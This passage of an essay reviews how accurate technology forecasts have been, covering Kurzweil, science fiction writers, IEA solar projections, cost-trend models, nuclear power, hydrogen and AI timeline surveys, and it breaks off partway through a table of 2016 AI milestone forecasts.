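Mullins also treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which Muehlhauser thinks led to some counterintuitive judgements. Suppose a forecaster in 1970 expects unemployment to rise to 9% in the 1980s and fall back to 6% by 2000, and it does. If it passed 6% on the way up in 1975, a scorer looking for the first such year will record an error of −25 years for a perfect forecast. This makes events seem to have happened earlier than forecast, and it may account for some of the impossible dates among the extreme errors. Forecasts of levels that rise steadily, such as the capacity of a computer chip, don't have this problem.

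Missing evidence could also skew the results, though it is harder to say in which direction. Mullins could not verify 43% of the assessable forecasts, partly for lack of time and partly for lack of information. It is usually easier to find a report that something happened than proof that it never did. If that was true here, the 435 verified forecasts include too few failures, and a larger share of the full set predicted change too soon.

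The lack of stated probabilities has the opposite effect, making forecasters seem to have expected technology sooner than they did. Under Mullins's rules, "will", "likely" and "probably" all mean that the forecaster expected the event. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of ten inventions has a 70% chance of arriving by 2000, and writes that each is likely. If those probabilities are right, about three of the inventions will not have arrived by 2000, and the scorer will record those forecasts as too fast. Inventions that the forecaster gave a 30% chance, but that arrived anyway, would offset these misses, but few people publish a list of things they consider unlikely.

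Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their 100 innovations. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant only that each innovation had a good chance, but rejected this because they also listed 25 "less likely" ones. They gave those even odds, give or take a factor of five, which allows odds of up to 5 to 1, or 83%, so they must have thought the main list more likely still. On Muehlhauser's reading, they expected five to ten of the 100 to be missing in 2000, but about 55 were.

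## Individual futurists who bet on fast change

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who became a director of engineering at Google, argues that people expect technology to progress linearly when it grows exponentially, and he bases his forecasts on exponential growth. Accurate forecasts would suggest that most people underestimate how much will change in ten years. Inaccurate ones would be harder to interpret, because Kurzweil may have overcorrected for a real bias.

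### Kurzweil's method

Kurzweil accepts that growth in any single technology eventually levels off, but he expects a new technology to take over each time. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes the result as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the one before. Kurzweil calls this the "Law of Accelerating Returns". In many fields he expects exponential growth at a rate that itself keeps rising.

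This second assumption matters more in longer-range forecasts. If a computer's performance doubles every two years, it improves 32-fold in ten years and about 1,000-fold in twenty. If the number of doublings per year also rises by 10% a year, the improvement is about 250-fold in ten years and about 400 million-fold in twenty. A forecaster who wrongly assumes this acceleration will overestimate performance by a factor of about 8 at ten years and about 400,000 at twenty.

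In a 2022 review of futurists' forecasts, the software engineer Dan Luu argues that Kurzweil also exaggerates the existing growth on which he bases his forecasts. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human longevity every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year, so people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. Luu puts the actual gain at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from reducing causes of early death. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

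Luu finds a similar problem in computing, where Kurzweil had much better data. Kurzweil fitted a curve to shrinking transistor sizes, and progress seemed to be accelerating because he included one point from before silicon chips. Luu recalls that engineers at the time widely expected the fastest shrinking to be temporary and smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual performance gains.

### One book, two horizons

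Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the world in 2009 and in 2019, so it contains one person's forecasts, made at the same time, for ten and twenty years ahead.

*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reported how volunteers scored Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, split the forecasts into 172 statements. Nine volunteers each rated between 10 and 172 statements, in random order, on a five-point scale from true to false. According to *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, he told them to allow two extra years, to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt, and not to mark down statements that seemed trivial. Volunteers on a separate website, Youtopia, could choose which of the same statements to rate.

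Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019, as reported in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* (2020).

| Forecasts made in 1999 | Assessors | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| For 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
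| For 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were less accurate than his ten-year ones. Different scoring rules may explain part of the gap, because the assessors judged the twenty-year predictions by the state of the world in 2019, without the two extra years allowed for the ten-year ones.

The assessors did not record the direction of each error, but most of the false statements they singled out described technology that had not arrived or that few people used. For example, Kurzweil was too early in expecting phone calls in 2019 to routinely include three-dimensional images so convincing that a caller could seem to be in the room. He was also too early in expecting a fully convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available by then.

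As in Kott and Perconti's assessment, some statements rated true may have been too slow, because the technology came early. But only 24% of the ratings for 2019 were true or weakly true, so even if all of those forecasts were too slow, the false ones would far outnumber them. In the two statements about 2019 that scored best, neither of which forecast fast progress, Kurzweil said that society would still have an underclass and that privacy would still be a political issue despite strong encryption.

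The ratings of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 are too evenly divided to show in the same way whether he expected too much change or too little. They do show that assuming fast growth did not make his ten-year predictions reliably right. If ordinary forecasts fail mainly because people assume change is linear, it should have.

### How one forecaster can score 86% and 7%

Kurzweil's own figures are much higher. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he rated 89 of 108 forecasts in the 1999 book "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", for a total of 94%. The better-known figure of 86% comes from a list of 147 forecasts, of which he counted 115 as correct and 12 as essentially correct, meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure would be 78%. Luu instead scored a Wikipedia list that an article repeating the 86% claim had cited as its source,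 and found that 7% of the forecasts were right.

The lists differ partly because scorers divide the same text differently. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that most local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements, and one assessor marked the first false and the second true, for a score of 50%. Someone who treated the sentence as a single forecast about intelligent roads would have scored it as wrong. Splitting can also lower a score, because if three statements depend on a fourth that proves false, the forecaster gets four failures instead of one.

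Vague wording leaves more to the assessor's judgment. Kurzweil forecast that by 2019 computing would be everywhere, so students would rarely have a problem because they lacked a computer. Armstrong's volunteers disagreed about this statement more than any other. An assessor could call it true with American universities in mind, or false with poor families in mind. Kurzweil knows what he meant, and may count a forecast as correct on a reading that few others would choose.

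Scorers also differ on how late a technology can arrive before the forecast counts as wrong. Kurzweil forecast that solar power would reach a tipping point around 2010. A reader of Armstrong's results objected to marking this wrong, because solar matched the price of grid electricity in Spain in 2012. The forecast succeeds only if scorers allow two years' grace. Either way, a test of Amara's law would record a timing error of +2 years, meaning the forecast was slightly too early.

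These choices can change a score greatly, but no assessor outside Kurzweil's circle gave him a score close to the one he gave himself. Armstrong concluded that he was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Alex Knapp of Forbes also found most of the forecasts for 2009 wrong, according to The New Atlantis. Kurzweil had predicted, for example, that progress in computing would bring continued economic expansion, but the United States was in recession for the first half of 2009.

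Another reader of Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware or medicine. Kurzweil forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, a signed timing error of −1. Some of the software advances he forecast for 2019, such as glasses that caption speech as people talk, had become possible only a few years before. His forecasts for life expectancy and for carbon nanotubes replacing silicon in computer chips were far too fast.

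### Three science fiction writers

Kurzweil is famous for his forecasts, so it helps to compare him with people who are famous for something else. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports on a study of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a consultancy, Arb Research, to collect and score their forecasts. He chose the three writers because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, without first checking how well they had predicted the future.

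Arb searched 475 files containing about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and ignored their stories. Karnofsky then used only forecasts with a horizon of at least 30 years. Most of the forecasts had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated forecasts. The last two columns of the table leave out ambiguous cases, and the final column is the total minus the forecasts about capability.

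| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct on capability | Correct on economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 41% | 19% |

All three predicted what technology would be able to do more accurately than how it would interact with the economy or culture. This fits Greenstein's view of early forecasts, although Asimov's 73% is based on only 15 forecasts.

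Arb also rated each forecast's difficulty, meaning how far it departed from what people expected at the time. On the more difficult forecasts, Asimov was right in 10 of 21 cases and Clarke in 14 of 24, but Heinlein in only 1 of 17. Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein unserious. He thought the three together might be called mediocre but not clueless, about what one would expect from thoughtful people making a modest effort. He acknowledged he had no benchmark for a good score, so others could read the same results differently.

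Across all three writers, 44% of the forecasts with a clear outcome were correct. The figure is 37% if every ambiguous case counts as wrong and 52% if every one counts as right. The science fiction writer John C. Wright, in *Robert Heinlein’s Famous Predictions*, judged Heinlein's 1950 forecasts "both bold and accurate" on the whole. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, had a language model extract and score the forecasts in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Arb had found 14 forecasts and the model found 15. Ten forecasts appeared in both lists, and seven of those received the same score.

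Arb's scores, like Armstrong's, do not show the direction of error, but nearly all the misses that Karnofsky quotes predicted change too early. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by 1983, but only a handful of probes had landed there by then. In 1960 he thought huge factories powered by nuclear fusion might extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century. In 1964 Asimov forecast that by 2014 even ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface. Heinlein predicted the end of cancer, the common cold and tooth decay, though elsewhere he predicted that people would still be looking for a cure for the cold.

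Their successes in communications were more impressive. Asimov forecast that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. Clarke said in 1964 that within perhaps fifty years people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were. Smartphones could display documents well before 2014, and mobile phones had spread widely by 2000, so both forecasts may have been somewhat too slow, though Arb counted them as correct. Some of the best forecasts about space were cautious. Asimov expected that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and a crewed expedition would be in planning.

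Asimov sometimes foresaw an invention but not how slowly people would take it up. Scientific American notes that many of the things he forecast are feasible today but not yet common. He also greatly overestimated the effect of automation, which he thought would have taken most people's jobs by 2014 and left them suffering from boredom.

Hindsight can make old forecasts seem more wrong than they were. Gavin Leech, who worked on the study for Arb, wrote that he often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under a different name. A scorer who missed such cases would conclude too often that forecasters had expected change too soon.

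### Luu's reply

Luu disagrees that the record is fine. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing forecasters by their results, and found that every one he examined had a poor record. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%, compared with Kurzweil's 7%. The others had made too few specific forecasts that had come due for him to give them a percentage, though he thought most of those few had failed. He read only part of Kaku's book, starting at the beginning to avoid picking out the failures.

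Here, too, most of the errors Luu describes came from expecting change to happen faster than it did. Kaku expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020, and Dixon expected paper-thin display sheets to be in significant use by 2005. Dixon made a different kind of error in expecting homes to have many phone lines, which extended the trend for a technology that mobile phones were about to replace. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler invited readers to extrapolate from the rising speed of travel, but airliners today fly no faster than they did then.

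The most relevant case for Amara's law is Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who wrote about space settlement. O'Neill had studied earlier futurists and concluded that most had underestimated technological change, and spaceflight in particular. Around 1980 he therefore predicted that there would be many space colonies by about 2010, with new ones under construction every year. None existed by then. O'Neill had accepted something close to the long-run half of Amara's law and adjusted his forecasts for it, but progress in spaceflight was about to slow.

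Luu attributes the futurists' failures to applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. He found that people with deep knowledge of a field did better. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who had worked at Amazon and Google, was right about half the time, and Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft had an "uncanny" sense of which technologies would matter. But Luu could not score the timing of the Microsoft forecasts, so the forecasts don't show whether experts expect change too soon or too late. He also chose the successful forecasters from memory, and acknowledges this may have biased the comparison. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones.

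### Who becomes a futurist

Futurists are not a random sample of forecasters, because publishers have little reason to print a book saying that daily life will be much the same in twenty years, and speakers who promise a revolution are more likely to attract an audience. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who repeated the 86% figure, founded Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course on exponential technologies, according to IEEE Spectrum. Luu also noticed that poor forecasters often use a few past successes to sell their next predictions and rarely examine their failures.

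*Futurism's Track Record*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become technically feasible, while futurists judge feasibility much better but often expect things too early. If so, Kurzweil could be right that most people expect too little and still be too fast himself. The essay presents this as an impression from reading many old predictions and histories, not as a systematic survey.

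## Forecasts of costs and adoption checked against yearly data

A forecast of the world's solar capacity in 2015 needs much less interpretation than Kurzweil's prediction about intelligent roads, because several organisations publish the actual figure. Forecasts of quantities also avoid most of the censoring problem, since a quantity has a value every year whether or not anything notable happens. When a forecaster publishes a figure for every year, a scorer can check the same forecast after one, five and ten years. If Amara's law holds, the forecast for a growing quantity should start above the actual figures and end below them.

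### Solar power in the World Energy Outlook

For most of the 2010s, the "New Policies Scenario" was the central projection in the *World Energy Outlook*, published every year by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known graph by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares this scenario with what happened. In each edition, the IEA projected that the amount of solar power installed per year would stay close to its level at the time. As installations grew, the IEA raised its starting point to match the new data, but again projected almost no change in the yearly amount.

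Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) reports that the editions of 2002 to 2010 projected 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) of solar additions in 2015. The 2018 edition projected that yearly additions would fall slowly to 90 GW in 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Additions were about 100 GW at the time, so the projections for the years in between are all roughly 90 to 100 GW.

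| Edition | Year checked | Horizon | Projected additions that year | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2019 | 1 year | 90–100 GW | 100–115 GW |
| 2018 | 2023 | 5 years | 90–100 GW | 350–450 GW |
| 2010 | 2015 | 5 years | 1–5 GW | 50 GW |
| 2005 | 2015 | 10 years | 1–5 GW | 50 GW |

Some of the actual figures are ranges because some organisations count the panels' rated output and others count the power that can reach the grid.

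After one year the projection was about right or slightly low. After five years the 2018 edition was too low by a factor of about four, and the 2010 edition by a factor of at least ten. The error grew with the horizon but never became an overestimate. A longer projection was further off. According to Energy Bulletin, the IEA expected in 2000 that the world would have 18 GW of total solar capacity by 2020. The world passed 18 GW in 2009, a signed timing error of −11 years, and had more than 700 GW by 2020.

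A forecast that assumes constant yearly additions has total capacity rising in a straight line at the current rate, which is too slow from the start when growth follows an S-curve.

Unearthed belongs to Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, but academic researchers have reached a similar conclusion. According to pv magazine, *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* reviewed every edition from 1993 to 2022 and found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections of renewable energy were far too low, especially for solar.

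A record that started earlier would include hopes that proved too high. In 1979 US President Jimmy Carter set a goal of getting 20% of the country's energy from the sun by 2000, counting wind, hydropower and wood as solar. Together, these sources supplied only about 6% in 2000. The contrast between Carter's hopes and the IEA's later caution may resemble the swing in mood that Ridley describes, though Carter was setting a goal rather than making a forecast, and no single forecaster made both the early overestimate and the later underestimate.

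### Whether a scenario is a forecast

The IEA replies that critics misread its work. Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* quotes the *Outlook*'s statement that "none of the scenarios should be viewed as a forecast". The central scenario assumes that governments carry out the policies they have already adopted or announced. It shows where those policies lead, so politicians can decide whether to change them.

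This defence is partly right, because subsidies in Germany and later in China paid for much of the growth in solar power, and a scenario that holds policy fixed leaves out later policy changes. If a subsidy law is due to expire in three years, the scenario includes its expiry, whereas a forecaster would estimate how likely the government is to renew it. If governments usually renew or strengthen their support, holding policy fixed will make the scenario's growth figures too low.

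However, the IEA made the same error in reports it did call forecasts. Carbon Brief compared the IEA's medium-term market reports from 2013 to 2016 with the actual growth of renewable power. In 2016, after a record year of 153 GW, the IEA forecast additions of 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. It later counted about 165, 180 and 180 GW. The forecast was about 10% too low in the first year and 27% too low in the third. New policies can't explain much of the gap over such a short period.

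In May 2020 the IEA expected the pandemic to hold back renewable power. A year later it raised its forecast for 2021 by nearly 40%, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021), because the disruption had mostly ended after the first quarter of 2020. Even if one rejects the *Outlook* as evidence, these short-range forecasts contradict the claim in Amara's law that people overestimate technological change in the short run.

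### Extending a cost trend

A forecaster could have ignored policy altogether and simply extended the past trend in costs. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested this approach in *How predictable is technological progress?*. Their model works with *y*, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, because a steady percentage fall in cost then becomes a straight line. Each year's value is

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

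Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative if costs are falling, and *n(t)* is a random shock. Economists call this a random walk with drift. If a shortage of silicon makes solar panels more expensive one year, the model predicts that the price will resume falling from the new, higher level rather than return to its old trend line.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift from the last *m* years and extend it:

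forecast = y(t) + τ × (estimated μ)

If a device cost $165 five years ago and costs $100 today, the estimated drift is −0.10 a year, and the forecast for ten years ahead is about $37.

This forecast can go wrong because new shocks will occur, and because five years of data give only a rough idea of the drift. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

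The first term in the bracket comes from new shocks, which accumulate, and the second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which recurs in every year of the forecast. With five years of data, the typical forecast error is 1.1 times *K* after one year, 3.2 times after five and 5.5 times after ten. After ten years, the error in the drift accounts for two-thirds of the squared forecast error. Farmer and Lafond estimate *K* at 0.15 for solar panels, which gives the $37 forecast a typical range of $16 to $84. With 33 years of data instead of five, it would have a narrower range of $21 to $63.

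In this model, forecast errors grow with the horizon, but their bias does not change. Shocks raise costs as often as they lower them, so forecasts at every horizon overestimate progress as often as they underestimate it. The model is therefore a useful description of a world in which Amara's law is false.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From every possible year in each record, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, using only the previous five years of data to estimate the drift. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, once the model allowed part of one year's shock to carry over into the next. That change roughly doubles the expected squared error.

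Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias in either direction. At longer horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, although few of the records were long enough to test this. Neither result fits Amara's law.

The choice of technologies probably excludes some forecasts that overstated how fast costs would fall. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether its cost was falling, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A technology whose cost fell for six years and then stopped falling might also fail their test, and forecasts made during those six years would have predicted too fast a decline.

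They also published a forecast for solar panels, with prices falling about 10% a year from $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their central forecast for 2024 was about $0.27, in 2013 dollars. By then Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for around $0.10 a watt, or about $0.08 in 2013 dollars. The forecast price was about three times the actual price, which was still within the model's 95% range. Many manufacturers were also losing money at that price, so the drop in price may overstate how far costs had fallen.

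### Cost and production

Many forecasters base cost forecasts on total past production instead of time, using an experience curve in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time that total doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives a figure of about 23% for solar panels. Someone who expects the total to double twice in ten years will therefore forecast a 41% fall in cost, but if it doubles four times, the same curve gives a 65% fall. A forecaster who underestimates adoption, as the IEA did, will underestimate the fall in cost even with a perfect experience curve.

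Lafond and colleagues tested experience curves on 51 technologies and found them only slightly more accurate than extending the trend over time. Production usually grows exponentially and smoothly, so each doubling takes about the same time and the two methods give similar forecasts. The test overstates even this small advantage, because the researchers gave the experience curve the true figures for future production, which a forecaster would not have had. *Forecasting Technological Innovation* (Bailey, Bui and colleagues, 2012) had found a clearer advantage for forecasts based on production, using 62 technologies.

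Lafond and colleagues warn that their records come from published experience curves, not from a representative sample. Researchers are more likely to publish a curve for a product that became cheaper. Much of the data also describes chemicals and comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. The finding that trends are unbiased over ten years is therefore based partly on plastics and solvents in the 1950s and 1960s.

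### Experts compared with trends

These back-tests show what a formula would have forecast, not what people believed. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks both experts' and models' forecasts for 2019 against the actual costs. The experts had estimated future costs in structured surveys, and the four statistical models were based on either time or production.

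CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies compared as nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which split water to make hydrogen. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead. In five of the six, the middle forecasts were higher than the actual cost, so both experts and models underestimated the pace of change. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* does not name the exception.

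The models did better than the experts, as quantitative methods had in the earlier studies by Fye and by Mullins. The models' middle forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often. The experts' ranges were too narrow, a common fault according to *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021).

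Costs fell faster than the trend, so the models also underestimated the decline, and experts' failure to extend the trend cannot be the whole explanation. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by new policies and by social and market forces. This would also explain why their result differs from that of Farmer and Lafond, who found no bias at similar horizons. Every forecast that Meng and colleagues scored was for 2019, so one decade of unusually fast progress in clean energy could push all the errors in the same direction. The six technologies are also closely related, and the researchers warn against generalising from them.

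Wind-power costs also fell much further between 2015 and 2020 than specialists surveyed in 2015 had predicted, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. When researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the experts expected costs in 2050 to be half what the earlier survey had suggested.

Experts answering surveys may be cautious because they have a reputation to protect and, unlike promoters, nothing to sell. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though the cost of solar had fallen that fast.

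### Nuclear power

Nuclear power and solar panels both came into use in the 1950s, but forecasters overestimated the growth of nuclear power and underestimated that of solar. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 reactors to be running in the United States by 2000, but only 104 were. Electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had planned for, construction costs rose, and utilities cancelled orders for more than a hundred reactors.

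Cost forecasts were wrong in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond cite research showing that for several decades forecasters underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three. Like the IEA with solar, they kept repeating their mistake despite many chances to learn from it. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that the Hinkley Point reactors in Britain were due to start in 2023. Builders were still working on them in October 2026, so the signed timing error is at least +3 years.

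The forecast of 1,000 reactors was made more than 25 years ahead, and it was too high by a factor of almost ten. A long horizon alone is therefore not enough to make a forecast underestimate change.

### Green hydrogen

Companies make green hydrogen by splitting water with renewable electricity. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (*Nature Energy*, 2025), Adrian Odenweller and Falko Ueckerdt followed 190 projects over three years and compared companies' announcements with finished plants. Only 7% of the capacity announced for 2023 was finished on schedule.

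Some of the other plants may open later, but at a horizon of two or three years the announcements were much too fast.

Meanwhile, the capacity companies announced for 2030 nearly tripled in three years, to 422 GW. Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimate that without a price on carbon, building all of it would take about $1.3 trillion in subsidies, far more than governments had promised.

Companies that announce plants have an incentive to promote them by naming an early date. Independent experts were less optimistic about the technology. *Water electrolysis* reports a survey in which 22 people from industry and universities expected the cost of the cheaper kind of electrolyser to fall from $1,100 per kilowatt in 2015 to $700 in 2030. That is a fall of 36% in fifteen years, compared with 78% at solar's usual rate of 10% a year.

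Hydrogen clearly supports the short-run half of Amara's law. It provides no evidence yet on the long-run half, because the boom in announcements is only a few years old.

### Horizon or kind of technology

In these records, whether forecasts were too high or too low depends more on the technology than on how far ahead they were made. Projections of solar power were too low after five, ten and twenty years, and the one-year projection was not clearly too high. Forecasts of nuclear power were too high after more than twenty-five years, and announcements of hydrogen plants were too high after two years.

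A possible explanation is the size of the units. One gigawatt of solar power requires about two million 500-watt panels, all nearly identical and made in factories. A single nuclear reactor may provide the same capacity, but engineers adapt it to its site and spend years building it. A panel manufacturer can try an improvement and see the result within weeks, while a reactor builder may wait a decade. Buyers also risk less money on a panel. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* gives these lower risks as a reason small units can spread faster than large plants, and adds that the growth of small units is particularly hard to project.

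Hydrogen fits this pattern only in part. Electrolysers are fairly small, factory-made units, and two kinds were among the six technologies studied by Meng and colleagues, most of which became cheaper than forecast. But a hydrogen plant also needs pipes, compressors, cheap electricity and a customer willing to pay more than for hydrogen made from natural gas. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) separates the cost of the electrolyser stack from the costs of surrounding equipment and construction, and shows that different assumptions about how each part improves lead to very different forecasts. A forecaster could underestimate progress on the stack while overestimating progress on the whole plant, which is close to Greenstein's distinction between a working technology and its adoption.

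The forecasters' incentives could also explain much of the contrast that seems to come from the technology. The solar figures come from a cautious agency and the hydrogen figures from companies with something to gain, while the Atomic Energy Commission had the job of promoting nuclear power as well as regulating it. Solar and nuclear power are also famous examples because one did much better than expected and the other much worse, so comparing them may exaggerate any difference between small and large units.

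A fairer test would classify technologies before anyone knows how they turn out. The models that Meng and colleagues used forecast lower costs in 2030 than the experts did for technologies made of small, repeated units, and higher costs for less modular ones. In a few years, anyone will be able to check which forecasts were closer. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a related method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised, instead of estimating costs. Researchers then convert the ratings into an expected rate of improvement. Sievert and colleagues tried this in 2024 on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. The projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. But the experts gave their ratings after solar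 panels had already become cheap, and knowing this may have made the design seem simpler than it would have in 1990.

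## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Researchers have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive for more than sixty years, and since about 2021 forecasters have also predicted AI systems' scores on standard tests. Most of the long-range predictions whose dates have passed were too early, while many of the short-range forecasts of test scores were too low. This pattern appears to reverse Amara's law, partly because of how people score the forecasts.

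### Forecasts of human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an American economist and pioneer of AI, forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They still cannot in 2026, so his forecast was at least 41 years too early, about twice the twenty years he allowed. In the late 1950s Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, which was about thirty years too early.

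The website Boys Who Cried AI lists failed AI forecasts from 1958 onwards. One is from Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The list can't show how often forecasters expected progress too soon, because it leaves out those who were right or expected it too late.

Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a broader collection of 95 forecasts of when AI would arrive. They concluded that experts' forecasts contradicted each other and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the second conclusion to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

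All 95 forecasts concern much the same event, the arrival of human-level AI, which limits what they can show about the direction of error. Until it happens, the only forecasts that can be shown wrong are those that were too early, because their year has passed. If it happens in 2035, every forecast for a later year will turn out to be too late. Anyone scoring the forecasts before the event will therefore find errors in only one direction, even if the forecasts are unbiased.

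A popular explanation for early dates is that people hope to see the technology themselves. The writer Kevin Kelly proposed the "Maes–Garreau law", that most favourable predictions about a future technology place it as late as possible within the forecaster's own lifetime. On this theory, a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 would put AI about 50 years away, and a 60-year-old about 20. But AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted time to AI, which is almost no relationship. The law therefore probably doesn't hold for human-level AI, unless some other effect is hiding it.

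Forecasters seem to favour certain time horizons. According to *AI timeline predictions*, an early discussion of the same data, more than a third of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, describes Charles Platt's similar observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Thirty years is soon enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to ask which current research will lead to it.

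If forecasters always said that human-level AI was thirty years away, their forecasts would go from too early to too late even though the horizon never changed. For example, if human-level AI arrives in 2035, the forecasts made before 2005 were too early and those made since then were too late.

Surveys that ask for probabilities are even harder to score. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The overall median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. The groups' median dates for a 10% chance fell between 2020 and 2024. Those dates have passed without high-level machine intelligence, but this doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

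### The 2016 survey, ten years later

Forecasts of narrower tasks are easier to check. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016. They asked each researcher about a few milestones chosen at random from a list of 32, which ranged from folding laundry to proving theorems. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to.

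Some researchers estimated when each milestone would have an even chance of being feasible, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports their answers separately. Their median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones, and those ten years ended in mid-2026.

Alexander graded the list in 2023, and so did Patrick Levermore (2023) of the research group Rethink Priorities. The table shows most of the milestones with a median date of 2026 or earlier. "Year reached" is Alexander's judgement except where noted in the last column.

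| Milestone | Median year | Year reached | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | On time; graders agree |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | Not by 2023 | Too fast; graders agree |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2020–21 | 2021 | Up to half a year too fast; graders agree it happened |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2021 | Not by 2023 | Too fast, but disputed: an AI beat professionals in 2019, though not from a video of the screen |
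| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2021 | Not by 2023 | Too fast; graders agree |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2022 | A year too fast; disputed whether it happened |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 2022 | A year too fast; graders agree it happened |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021–22 | Not by 2023 | Too fast; graders agree |
| Handle telephone banking | 2022 | Not by 2023 | Too fast; graders agree |
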